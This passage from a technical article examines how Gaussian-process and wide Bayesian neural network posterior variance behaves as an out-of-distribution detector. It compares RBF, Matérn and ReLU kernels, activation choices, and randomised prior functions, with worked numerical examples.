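When there is little noise, one measurement almost fixes the function's value where it was taken. The remaining uncertainty comes from how much the function changes over half a length scale. More measurements at the same spot don't reduce it, so the variance mainly reflects distance from the data. With more noise ($s=1$), a single measurement is unreliable, so the variance also depends on the number of neighbours until there are enough to average out most of the noise.

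The variance is also lower when the neighbours lie on both sides of $x^*$, because the function can vary little between two known values. With $s=0.02$ and one training point half a length scale away on each side, the variance is 0.04, compared with 0.22 for 100 points on one side.

At the training spot itself, the variance is $s/(m+s)$. For $s=0.02$, this is about 0.02 with one point, 0.002 with 10 and 0.0002 with 100. A detector with a threshold of 0.6 flags none of the three. AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, so density can change a benchmark score even when it doesn't change which inputs the deployed detector flags.

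Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, give the most precise description of the link to density. They study the leverage score, a measure of how much one observation influences a fitted function. The GP variance equals this score times $s/n$. Their result covers Matérn kernels, a family in which a parameter $\nu$ sets the smoothness of the functions. The exponential kernel is the member with $\nu=\tfrac12$, and the RBF kernel is the limit as $\nu$ grows. Where $p(x)$ is positive and continuous, their formula for $d$-dimensional inputs translates into

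$$v(x)\approx c\left(\frac{s}{n\,p(x)}\right)^{2\nu/(2\nu+d)},$$

where $c$ depends on the kernel but not on $x$. This is a negative power of the density, not a constant minus the density. For the exponential kernel in one dimension the power is $\tfrac12$, so quadrupling the density halves the variance. With $l=1$ and $s=1$, the formula gives about 0.071 for 100 training points per unit length and 0.035 for 400. The exponent shrinks as $d$ grows, so density makes less difference in higher dimensions.

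The formula describes an idealised fit to the true density. Pauwels and colleagues prove that a random sample can replace the density when $\lambda^2\sqrt n$ is large, where $\lambda$ corresponds to $s/n$. For a GP with fixed noise, this quantity is $s^2/n^{3/2}$, which goes to zero, so their proof does not cover this case. They call the condition loose, so the approximation may well hold anyway. They also conjecture that the result fails for the RBF kernel. In their simulations with a piecewise constant density, the RBF score near a jump depended on the density some distance away, whereas the Matérn scores depended only on the density nearby.

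Lederer and colleagues tested the link between density and variance at a single query point, $x=1$. They drew training inputs from the interval between 0.5 and 1.5, first uniformly and then from the density $4|1-x|$, which is zero at the query. The query is therefore OOD at any threshold under the previous section's density definition. With the RBF and exponential kernels, the variance at the query still fell towards zero as data accumulated. This is consistent with the bounds, which also approach zero, though more slowly than in the uniform case. With a cubic polynomial kernel and a neural-network kernel, neither of which depends on distance alone, the variance fell at the same rate for both densities.

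So with enough data, a fixed threshold will accept low-density inputs as long as training points keep appearing nearby. D'Angelo and Henning note that a KDE becomes exact as the data grow without limit and $l$ shrinks to zero. The two bounds determine the GP variance in that limit. Let $l$ shrink in proportion to $n^{-a}$, with $0<a<1/d$ and the noise variance fixed. Around any point where the density is positive and continuous, the number of training points within a small fixed fraction of $l$ keeps growing, as Lederer and colleagues prove, so the upper bound forces the variance to 0. At any fixed distance $\delta$ from the support, the lower bound forces the variance to 1, because $e^{-\delta^2/l^2}$ falls much faster than $n$ grows.

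In this limit, the variance therefore indicates whether a point is in the support. It is zero wherever the density is positive, whether high or low. Of the definitions in the previous section, the GP can meet only "farther than $\tau$ from the support, in stated coordinates".

### More data can weaken the guarantee

If the length scale $l$ stays fixed, the factor $n/s$ weakens the lower bound as the number of training points $n$ grows. The bound guarantees a variance of 0.9 only beyond a distance of $l\sqrt{\ln(10n/s)}$. With $s=0.02$, this distance is 3.0 length scales for 20 training points and 4.5 for a million, and it continues to grow slowly without limit as $n$ increases.

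It also reflects a real property of the RBF kernel. *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* (Vazquez and Bect, 2009) proves that if noise-free training points gradually fill any region, however small, the RBF variance goes to zero everywhere, including at points arbitrarily far away. The functions in an RBF prior are analytic, so their exact values on one small region determine them everywhere. Such a prior excludes pairs like $g$ and $r$ in the previous section, which agree on the whole training interval and differ outside it.

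Matérn kernels avoid this. Vazquez and Bect show that for these kernels the noise-free variance goes to zero only where training points come arbitrarily close. Their proof constructs a smooth bump around $x^*$ that is zero at every training input. The bump has a finite norm under a Matérn kernel, so the worst-case error at $x^*$, and therefore the variance, can't go to zero. An RBF kernel doesn't allow such a bump, because the functions in its space are analytic, and an analytic function that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere.

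For the exponential kernel in one dimension, the guarantee takes a simple form. Once the function's values at the nearest points on either side are known exactly, points further out add nothing. If no training point lies within $r$ of $x^*$, it follows that

$$v(x^*)\ge\frac{1-e^{-2r/l}}{1+e^{-2r/l}}=\tanh(r/l),$$

whatever the noise level and however many training points there are. This exceeds 0.9 beyond about 1.5 length scales, even with unlimited data.

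The exponential kernel gives high variance even near the data, because the functions it describes are very rough. Half a length scale from a single training point, with $s=0.02$, its variance is 0.64, compared with 0.24 for the RBF kernel. Anyone using it would have to compensate with a longer length scale or denser data. Smoother Matérn kernels are a compromise between the exponential and RBF kernels.

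Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, argue that the RBF kernel should never be the default, and they recommend Matérn kernels with $\nu=\tfrac32$ or $\tfrac52$ when there is no real prior knowledge. They placed noise-free data on a grid in the square $[1,2]^2$ and computed the variance over $[-2,2]^2$ with $l=2$. The variance rose quickly outside the data square with Matérn kernels, but with the RBF kernel it was essentially zero on the neighbouring square $[0,1]^2$ and small over the rest of the domain.

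That is a serious failure for a detector, but it doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the farthest corner of their domain is only about 2.1 length scales from the data and the bound requires noise. Noise keeps the RBF detector from being badly overconfident at large distances, but the detector can still be badly overconfident at one or two length scales. Karvonen and Oates add that estimating $l$ from the data does not solve the noise-free problem.

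In practice an RBF model is rarely noise-free, because $K$ is too close to singular for a computer to invert reliably. With $l=2$ and 21 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, Karvonen and Oates put its condition number, which measures how much the inversion amplifies rounding errors, above $10^{24}$. Double-precision arithmetic can handle condition numbers only up to somewhere between $10^{16}$ and $10^{20}$. Software therefore adds a small artificial noise variance, $10^{-8}$ by default in the GPy package and $10^{-6}$ in GPyTorch. This setting also affects which inputs the detector is certain to flag. With 20 training points, the lower bound guarantees a variance of 0.9 beyond 4.9 length scales with GPy's default and beyond 4.4 with GPyTorch's.

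### Noise, kernel and distance

The variance formula assumes Gaussian noise. With class labels and a logistic likelihood, the posterior has no such formula, and the labels generally affect the variance. D'Angelo and Henning acknowledge that the density argument does not carry over directly. In a two-dimensional classification experiment, they found that networks resembling an RBF kernel still had useful uncertainty, but they say that explaining this needs more theory. Coding two classes as $-1$ and 1 and fitting a GP regression, as they do for pairs of digits, avoids the problem. The bounds then hold, because they depend only on the inputs and on the $s$ in the formula. But the true noise is no longer Gaussian, so the variance is harder to interpret as a degree of belief.

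The bounds also assume that the kernel and its length scale are fixed. Builders usually tune $l$ and $s$ to make the observed labels probable, so the detector depends on the labels after all. Suppose 20 training points have $s=0.02$ and $l=1$, and a new input lies 5 units from the nearest one. Its variance is almost exactly 1. If the labels vary very smoothly and tuning raises $l$ to 10, the same input is only half a length scale away, and its variance is at most 0.24. A detector with a threshold of 0.6 now accepts the input, although the training inputs have not changed.

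Finally, the distance must reflect differences that matter for the task. Suppose one of the inputs is a pressure that normally varies by 100 pascals, and $l=1$ for every input. If the pressure is recorded in pascals, an ordinary variation spans 100 length scales and the detector flags nearly everything. If it is recorded in bars, the same variation spans 0.001 length scales, and even a variation ten times larger would go unnoticed. Rescaling each input can fix the units, but Euclidean distance can still be a poor measure of similarity for images, even though every pixel already has the same unit.

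## Check the prior that the architecture implies

The guarantees for the RBF kernel depend on the prior variance being the same at every input and on the covariance between two function values falling towards zero as the inputs move apart. Someone who builds a wide BNN chooses a kernel indirectly, through the architecture and weight prior, and can check whether that kernel has both properties; the ReLU kernel has neither.

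### How a wide network becomes a Gaussian process

Take a network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $H$ units and one output:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{H}w_j\,h(u_j(x)),\qquad u_j(x)=a_j+\sum_{k=1}^{d}W_{jk}x_k.$$

Here $h$ is the activation function. Under the prior, all weights and biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$, the input weights $\sigma_w^2/d$ and the output weights $\sigma_w^2/H$. The hidden units therefore add independent, identically distributed terms to the output, and by the central limit theorem their sum becomes Gaussian as $H$ grows. By the multivariate version of the theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, so $f$ becomes a GP. Dividing the output weight variance by $H$ keeps the variance of the sum from growing with $H$.

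The kernel of this GP is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[h(u)\,h(u')\big],$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are one hidden unit's values at $x$ and $x'$ before the activation. They are jointly Gaussian with covariance $k_0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,x\cdot x'/d$. Once $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are set, the activation function alone determines the kernel.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extend the argument to deeper networks layer by layer. If the previous layer is already a GP, its kernel replaces $k_0$ and the same formula gives the next kernel. They call the result a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Their main derivation lets the layers become infinitely wide one after another. In a real network all the layers are finite at once, so the units of a deeper layer are not independent, and the ordinary central limit theorem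 is not enough, as *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) notes. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, use a less common version of the theorem to prove the limit when all the layers grow together. Their proof covers every continuous activation function that grows no faster than linearly, including ReLU. Similar limits hold for convolutional networks with many channels and attention networks with many heads, according to *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

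These results concern the prior, but a detector uses the posterior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior over functions also converges if the likelihood is bounded and continuous and depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. For the posterior variance to converge, the corresponding averages under the prior must converge too. For regression with Gaussian noise, the variance formula of the previous section then applies with the network's kernel in place of the RBF kernel, and the variance again doesn't depend on the labels.

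Hron and colleagues tested how closely the posteriors of networks with three hidden layers match the GP posterior at four widths, from 1 to 1,000 units. At each width, they drew two million networks from the prior and kept each one with a probability proportional to its likelihood, which is slow but gives exact posterior samples. As the width increased, the posterior mean and variance approached those of the GP until the plots were indistinguishable. Even at width 1,000, they kept fewer than 1 in 200 draws on a tiny training set, so the method is unusable on practical problems.

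Matthews and colleagues compared GPs with ReLU networks that had three hidden layers of 50 units each. The two agreed closely on five of six small datasets. The exception was a yacht-design dataset, where the finite network predicted held-out data better than the GP. That dataset had six inputs, the most of any they tried. They also found that, at a given width, deeper networks are further from their GP limit. They caution against extrapolating to larger or higher-dimensional data.

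### What the ReLU kernel depends on

For ReLU the expectation has an exact formula, which Cho and Saul derived in 2009. With biases included, as Lee and colleagues give it, the kernel for one hidden layer is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2\pi}\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}\;\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{k_0(x,x')}{\sqrt{k_0(x,x)\,k_0(x',x')}}.$$

It is easiest to read without biases. Then $k_0$ is proportional to $x\cdot x'$ and $\theta$ is simply the angle between the two inputs. If we also choose the weight variances so that the prior variance at $x$ is $\lVert x\rVert^2$, we get the form in *Quadrature-based features for kernel approximation* (2018):

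$$k(x,x')=\frac{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

The kernel depends on the norms of the inputs and the angle between them. The distance $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ does not determine it, as three pairs of points in the plane show:

| Pair of inputs | Distance | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (10, 0) | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
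| (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The two points that are furthest apart are perfectly correlated, and the two that are closest together are uncorrelated. An RBF kernel with $l=1$ would give almost the opposite result. D'Angelo and Henning also conclude from plots that the comparison with a density estimate fails for this kernel because the prior variance is not constant and the covariance does not track distance.

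### A faint copy of a training input

The lack of biases makes it possible to prove that a detector fails, in a few lines and without the wide limit. ReLU has the property that $h(cz)=c\,h(z)$ for any $c>0$. If we multiply the input by $c$, every hidden unit's value is multiplied by $c$, and so is the output. For every setting of the weights,

$$f(cx;w)=c\,f(x;w),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \operatorname{Var}[f(cx)]=c^2\operatorname{Var}[f(x)].$$

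Suppose there is one training point $x$, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.02. The posterior variance at $x$ is $1-1/1.02\approx0.0196$. At $2x$ it is four times as large, 0.078. At the faint input $x/10$, which is not in the training data, it is 0.0002, a hundredth of the variance at $x$.

More data cannot fix this, because the scaling rule holds for any dataset, width and depth, and for any distribution over the weights, including a poor approximation to the posterior or a deep ensemble. At any threshold, a detector that accepts an image also accepts every dimmer copy of it. At the zero input, all the networks output exactly 0, so they agree perfectly. If the images are bright strokes on a background of zeros, the zero input is a blank image. If the builder first subtracts the average training image from every image, the zero input represents that average, a grey blur that belongs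 to no class.

The posterior variance grows with $c^2$, so the raw score is too low for faint inputs. Dividing by the prior variance removes this growth, because the prior variance grows by the same factor. But the ratio is then 0.0196 at every positive multiple of $x$, so the corrected score is the same for the training point and a copy a thousand times brighter.

### What biases and normalised inputs change

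If the network has biases, its output at $x=0$ is no longer fixed and the exact scaling rule fails. Take one hidden layer with $\sigma_w^2=\sigma_b^2=1$ and $d=2$, the values D'Angelo and Henning use in their two-dimensional ReLU experiments. The prior variance is then $1.5+\lVert x\rVert^2/4$, which still grows without limit as $x$ moves away from the origin. It is 1.5 at the origin, 3.5 at $(2,2)$ and 201.5 at $(20,20)$.

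Biases do help near the origin, but the benefit depends on the units of the inputs. After one observation at $(2,2)$ with noise variance 0.02, the posterior variance is 0.02 at that point and 0.62 at $(0.2,0.2)$, so the faint input is now more uncertain. If the training point is instead $(20,20)$ and the noise variance is 2% of the prior variance there, the same ratio as in the bias-free example, the posterior variance is 3.95 at the training point and 1.22 at the unseen point $(2,2)$. The faint input is again more certain because a bias variance of 1 is small compared with inputs of this size.

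Another option is to rescale every input to the same norm, as Lee and colleagues do with their images. The prior variance is then constant. *Deep Neural Networks as Point Estimates for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2021) points out that on the unit sphere the kernel depends only on the dot product. Since $\lVert x-x'\rVert^2=2-2\cos\theta$ there, the covariance falls with distance. Rescaling partly repairs both properties, but it discards all information about brightness, so a faint copy of an image becomes identical to the original. The covariance also falls slowly, and more slowly as layers are added. Without biases, two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. These are the lowest possible correlations for images whose pixel values are never negative, because such images cannot be more than a right angle apart. Lee and colleagues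 show the same effect in plots of networks with biases, and in the limit of infinite depth all inputs become perfectly correlated.

### Two clusters and two rings

D'Angelo and Henning tested these kernels on two small regression problems, the two clusters with 20 training points and the two concentric rings with 50. For infinitely wide networks, they computed the GP posterior exactly. For finite networks, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws weight settings from the posterior by simulating a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the probable weights. Given enough steps, its samples follow the exact posterior, so it is the usual reference method when no formula exists. They ran five chains of 5,000 steps and kept 1,000 samples.

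On the clusters, the mean predictions of every architecture tested fitted the training region well, but the uncertainty elsewhere differed widely between architectures. To see the effect of the ReLU kernel, we can simplify the problem by replacing each cluster with one training point at its centre, $(2,2)$ or $(-2,-2)$, and keeping the noise variance at 0.02. The table compares the posterior variance for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and for an RBF kernel with $l=1$.

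| Input | Distance to nearest training point | RBF variance | ReLU variance | ReLU variance as a share of its prior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), a training point | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| (0, 0) | 2.8 | above 0.99 | 0.36 | 24% |
| (4, 4) | 2.8 | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 8% |
| (2, −2) | 4 | above 0.99 | 1.70 | 48% |

The inputs $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$ are equally far from the data, but the variance at one is twice that at the other. Dividing by the prior variance reverses their order. The ReLU detector still has some use here, because all three unseen inputs score well above the training point, but its score does not measure distance from the data.

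The rings are a harder test, because their common centre is empty but has data on all sides. The ReLU networks, infinite and finite, did not give high enough uncertainty to detect outliers at the centre or in the gap between the rings. The RBF kernel did, as did a network built from RBF units. We can again check this with a simplified version, which has 25 points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 3.5, 25 on a circle of radius 8.5, and the same noise and prior variances as before. For the one-layer ReLU kernel, the variance at the centre falls from 1.5 before the data to about 0.05 after. For the RBF kernel, it stays above 0.99. The variance falls so far with the ReLU kernel because it has no length scale beyond which a training point stops mattering. Its covariance between the centre and a training point rises with distance, from 1.71 for the inner circle to 2.23 for the outer.

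D'Angelo and Henning report that the uncertainty of finite networks already resembled that of the GP limit at moderate widths, and their HMC settings cover widths of 5 and 100. They judged this by eye from plots of problems with two inputs and few data points. Matthews and colleagues provide some numerical support, though they measured prediction quality, not OOD detection. The yacht result is a reason not to assume that a narrow network with many inputs behaves like its limit. The posterior of such a network is not a GP, and the labels can affect its variance.

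### The scale of the weight prior

The argument for the limit works only if the weight variance shrinks as the layers widen. The usual prior from the first section gives every weight the same variance $\sigma_0^2$, whatever the width. With 100 hidden units and $\sigma_0^2=1$, the output weights contribute 100 times as much prior variance as they would with a variance of $1/100$. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 units and no biases, the factor is $100^3$, or one million.

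D'Angelo and Henning compared the two priors on a one-dimensional regression problem, using HMC and the same network for both. Both posteriors fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was vastly different. GP algebra shows why a good fit reveals so little about the prior. Take an RBF kernel, one training point with label $y$, and noise variance 0.02, and multiply the kernel by 100:

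| | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at the training point | 0.980 $y$ | 0.9998 $y$ |
| Posterior variance at the training point | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |
| Posterior variance far away | 1 | 100 |
| Distance at which the variance reaches 0.6 | 0.95 length scales | 0.08 length scales |

The two priors give nearly the same result at the training point but different results away from it. A validation set drawn from the training distribution therefore cannot show which prior is better for detection, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would flag nearly everything under the larger prior.

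In this example the whole kernel was multiplied by a constant, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. The AUROC would not change, and only the threshold would need adjusting. Changing the scale of the weights but not of the biases also changes the shape of the kernel, and therefore the ranking.

### Plot the prior before training

A practitioner can check for these problems before training by drawing 1,000 weight settings from the prior, running each network on the same inputs, and computing the variance of the outputs at each input and their covariance for each pair of inputs. If the outputs are close to Gaussian, 1,000 draws give each variance to within about 5%. The inputs should include ordinary training inputs, dimmed and brightened copies of them, the zero input, the average training input, and a few examples of what the detector is meant to flag. For a wide ReLU network, the formula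 makes sampling unnecessary. The tanh activation has no known formula, so D'Angelo and Henning estimated its kernel from 100,000 samples. They warn that small errors in such estimates can give the matrix $K$ negative eigenvalues, which no true covariance matrix has.

The next step is to make two plots. One shows the prior variance at each input, which should be roughly flat because any slope is a difference in uncertainty that has nothing to do with the data. Henning and colleagues found that the variance is not flat with ReLU kernels and is closer to flat with a network using the error function, an S-shaped activation.

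The other plot shows the covariance of each pair of outputs against the distance between the two inputs. For an RBF kernel, the points lie on a single curve that falls to zero, but this isn't true of the common architectures that Henning and colleagues tried, including the one with the error function. The distance at which the covariance becomes negligible indicates how far an input must be from the data for its variance to return fully to the prior variance. If the covariance never becomes negligible, training points can lower the variance at any distance. The two constant functions from the first section give a flat plot of the prior variance, but their covariance equals that variance at every distance, so labels from one small region removed the disagreement everywhere.

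## Choose a prior whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and count its cost

The RBF kernel has a constant prior variance and a covariance that shrinks with distance. Changing a network's activation function, reshaping its weight prior, or adding a fixed random function to each sampled network can bring it close to both properties. The drawback is in prediction, because a model that is highly uncertain far from its data also has a high estimate of its own error there.

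### Cosine units and RBF units

If every hidden unit applies a cosine, the wide-network kernel has a closed form, which D'Angelo and Henning give for one hidden layer:

$$k_{\cos}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\Big(e^{-\sigma_w^2\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2d}+e^{-\sigma_w^2\lVert x+x'\rVert^2/2d\,-\,2\sigma_b^2}\Big).$$

The term in $x-x'$ is an RBF kernel with length scale $l=\sqrt d/\sigma_w$. The full kernel approaches an RBF kernel when the other two terms are negligible.

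The term in $x+x'$ correlates each input with its mirror image through the origin. For an exact mirror pair it equals $e^{-2\sigma_b^2}$ at any norm, so D'Angelo and Henning's statement that it vanishes quickly for inputs of moderate norm holds for most pairs but not all. The centres of their two clusters, $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$, are a mirror pair. With their $\sigma_b^2=1$, and leaving aside the output bias, one label at $(2,2)$ lowers the variance at $(-2,-2)$ by less than 2%. A larger $\sigma_b^2$ shrinks this effect further, and drawing the hidden biases uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$ removes it exactly.

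The constant $\sigma_b^2$ comes from the output bias, which shifts a sampled function by the same amount everywhere. With $\sigma_w^2=\sigma_b^2=1$ and noise variance 0.02, a single label lowers the variance at every distant input from 1.5 to 0.84. More labels can lower it further, but never below the RBF term's contribution of 0.5. Fixing the output bias at zero prevents this reduction. If the mirror term is also removed, the variance bounds for the RBF kernel apply after rescaling.

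The length scale also needs attention because it grows with the number of inputs. For 784 pixels and $\sigma_w^2=1$, it is 28, which is also the largest possible distance between two images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The RBF term would therefore give any two images a correlation of at least 0.61.

An RBF network takes a more direct route. Each unit has a centre $\mu_j$ in input space and outputs $\exp(-\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_g^2)$, a bump of width $\sigma_g$. If the prior scatters the centres around the origin with variance $\sigma_\mu^2$ in each direction, the wide limit has the kernel

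$$k(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+A\,e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2\sigma_m^2}\,e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma_s^2}\,e^{-\lVert x'\rVert^2/2\sigma_m^2},$$

where $\sigma_m^2=2\sigma_\mu^2+\sigma_g^2$, $\sigma_s^2=2\sigma_g^2+\sigma_g^4/\sigma_\mu^2$ and $A=\sigma_w^2(1+2\sigma_\mu^2/\sigma_g^2)^{-d/2}$. The middle exponential is an RBF kernel. The outer two form an envelope that is nearly flat while both inputs are close to the origin compared with $\sigma_m$, and becomes flat everywhere as $\sigma_\mu$ grows without limit.

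Far from the origin, the envelope goes to zero and the uncertainty shrinks with it. An input too far from every centre activates no unit, so every sampled network outputs only its bias there. D'Angelo and Henning saw this at the edges of their plots and suggest a larger $\sigma_\mu$. The table gives the consequences for $\sigma_g=1$, omitting the output bias.

| Spread of centres, $\sigma_\mu$ | Prior variance at distance 3, as a share of that at the origin | The same at distance 10 | Mean squared unit output at the origin, 2 inputs | The same, 10 inputs |
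|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | almost 0 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 84% | 14% | 0.020 | 0.000000003 |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 0.001 | 0.000000000000003 |

Spreading the centres flattens the envelope but leaves fewer of them near any given input. With two inputs, larger output weights can compensate, and D'Angelo and Henning set $\sigma_w^2$ to 200 for these networks. With ten inputs and $\sigma_\mu=5$, fewer than one network in 50,000 would have any of its 500 centres within two widths of the origin. The formula still gives a prior variance there, but the outputs of a handful of sampled networks would show none of it.

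Dividing the kernel by the prior standard deviations at $x$ and $x'$ also removes the envelope. If there is no output bias, this leaves exactly $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma_s^2}$. The posterior variance divided by the prior variance therefore behaves like the variance under an RBF kernel, with more noise on training points where the prior variance is low. The same division failed for ReLU because the ReLU correlation depends on the angle. Even here, the division needs enough units near the input for both variances to be measurable.

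### Activations designed for a kernel

Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, work backwards from the kernel to the activation. Their targets are the Matérn kernels, which are stationary, meaning that they depend only on $x-x'$. They take the kernel's Fourier transform, split it into two conjugate factors and transform one factor back. Up to scale, the result is

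$$h(u)=u^{\nu-1/2}\,e^{-\sqrt{2\nu}\,u/l}\ \text{ for } u>0,\qquad h(u)=0\ \text{ otherwise}.$$

For $\nu=\tfrac12$ this is a step that decays exponentially. For $\nu=\tfrac32$ it rises and then decays. As $\nu$ grows, it approaches the bell shape of an RBF unit.

The resulting prior is only locally stationary. The hidden biases determine where the bumps are located, so a finite bias variance gives the kernel the same kind of Gaussian envelope as an RBF network, with $\sigma_m^2=2\sigma_b^2+l^2$. For $\sigma_b=10$ and $l=1$, the prior variance stays within 10% of its value at the origin out to a distance of about 4.6. Meronen and colleagues claim the link to the Matérn kernel only for one infinitely wide hidden layer.

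Their formula also assumes input weights of $+1$ or $-1$, which is a problem when there is more than one input. With two inputs, a unit whose weights have opposite signs computes the same value at the origin and at $(t,t)$, and half of all units are like this if the signs are independent. The covariance between the function values at these two points is then at least half the prior variance at the origin, however large $t$ is. The derivation is safe for a one-dimensional input, but in higher dimensions a builder should plot the covariance before relying on it.

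*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021), a follow-up by the same group, proves that periodic activations make the limiting prior stationary over the whole input space, which removes the envelope. With a sinusoidal unit and a uniform phase, the covariance is proportional to the average of $\cos\big(w\cdot(x-x')\big)$ over the prior on the input weights $w$. This average is the Fourier transform of that prior, so the choice of weight distribution determines the kernel. Gaussian weights give the RBF kernel, and Student-t weights, which are occasionally very large, give a Matérn kernel. The match is exact for sinusoidal units and approximate for triangle waves and a periodic version of ReLU.

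This is the strongest result on activations for a detector, because the prior stays the same however far away the input is. However, the result concerns only the prior. The paper also reports that optimisation and approximate inference were harder with periodic activations than with ordinary ones. The non-periodic Matérn activations output almost zero for most inputs, which can also slow training, but Meronen and colleagues usually solved this with a suitable learning rate.

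Meronen and colleagues also tested their activations on images. They trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and measured the spread of outputs on all ten, approximating the posterior with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at each prediction. The Matérn networks separated known from unknown classes, more clearly for smaller $\nu$, while the ReLU network did not. The ReLU and Matérn-5/2 models both had 97% accuracy. The new activation was in a single layer on top of a pre-trained image network, so the relevant distances were between that network's features, not between images.

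### Impose a prior on chosen inputs

Another approach is to keep an ordinary activation and find a weight prior that makes the network's functions behave like draws from a chosen GP. Matsubara, Oates and Briol (2020) construct such a prior in *The Ridgelet Prior* and bound its error for finite networks, whereas the classical limit describes only infinite ones. They conclude that a BNN can approximate any GP with a sufficiently regular covariance function. In proof-of-concept experiments on regression problems, the constructed prior could outperform an unstructured one.

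Functional variational inference brings in the GP during training instead. Ordinary variational inference fits a simple distribution $q$ over the weights by rewarding it for explaining the labels and penalising its divergence from the weight prior. The functional version penalises divergence between function values:

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(D\mid f)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f_R)\,\Vert\,p(f_R)\big),$$

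where $f_R$ contains the function's values at a set of inputs $X_R$ and $p$ is the chosen GP. A computer can evaluate the penalty only at inputs that someone supplies.

D'Angelo and Henning point out that all these methods need such a set $X_R$ and impose the desired behaviour only there. Even a perfect match on $X_R$ doesn't guarantee that behaviour elsewhere. For example, with $X_R=[-5,5]$, a prior could draw $f$ from a GP with an RBF kernel and $l=1$, then replace its values at every $x$ above 5 with $f(5)$ and at every $x$ below $-5$ with $f(-5)$. This prior matches the GP exactly on $X_R$ and has variance 1 everywhere, but one label at $x=5$ with noise variance 0.02 reduces the variance at $x=1000$ to about 0.02.

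*Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) presents a more recent method of this kind, with the same limit. The method trains a BNN to match a GP over a range of inputs, and the paper warns that the network may be overconfident or too uncertain far outside that range. To address this, the method uses a trainable activation with periodic behaviour, motivated by the 2021 stationarity result. Extrapolation then depends more on the activation than on the matching.

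For a detector, $X_R$ has to include the inputs on which the networks should disagree, so the builder must collect or generate OOD inputs, or at least choose a region that contains them, before training. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to training on OOD data, in which a network learns from examples of outliers to be uncertain about them. Both methods require knowing in advance where the OOD inputs lie, and disagreement was attractive because it seemed not to require this. With two input dimensions, a grid of 100 points may cover everything of interest, but a grid with ten values for each of 784 pixels would have $10^{784}$ points.

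Outlier training needs out-of-distribution examples, since it teaches the network to be uncertain about them. $X_R$, however, may overlap with the training inputs, because the labels reduce the prior variance wherever there are data. A builder can therefore choose a large region without knowing where the support ends. D'Angelo and Henning don't count the need for $X_R$ as a flaw in these methods, since they see no intrinsic connection between Bayesian inference and OOD detection.

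### Add a random function to each network

Randomised prior functions need no such set. Each member of an ensemble outputs $f_\theta(x)+g(x)$, where $f_\theta$ is a trainable network and $g$ is the member's own fixed random function. Training fits the sum to the labels, so $f_\theta$ learns $y-g(x)$ at the training inputs, which cancels the differences between members there. Elsewhere, the members still differ by whatever part of $g$ their trained networks do not cancel.

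In one case this gives exact posterior draws. Let $g$ be a draw from a GP with kernel $k$, let the trained part be kernel regression with the same kernel, and add fresh noise of variance $s$ to the labels for each member. With $B=(K+sI)^{-1}$, the variance across members is

$$k(x^*,x^*)-2\,\mathbf k_*^\top B\,\mathbf k_*+\mathbf k_*^\top B\,(K+sI)\,B\,\mathbf k_*=k(x^*,x^*)-\mathbf k_*^\top B\,\mathbf k_*,$$

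which is the GP posterior variance. With trained neural networks the equality is no longer guaranteed, but the derivation identifies what to worry about. If $g$ is so simple that its values at the training inputs reveal its values elsewhere, $f_\theta$ can cancel it everywhere.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found this with the usual choice of $g$, a randomly initialised ReLU network. Their paper is about exploration in reinforcement learning, but they first tested the method on regression. They drew a function from a GP on the interval from 0 to 10 and placed 50 training points in each of three tight clusters. An ensemble with ReLU priors became confident between the clusters, although its predictions there were poor. So did an ordinary bootstrapped ensemble, whose members train on differently weighted data. The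 sampled ReLU priors were nearly straight lines over this interval, so their values at the clusters almost determined their values in the gaps.

Their alternative is a randomised Fourier network (RFN), a fixed layer of random cosines:

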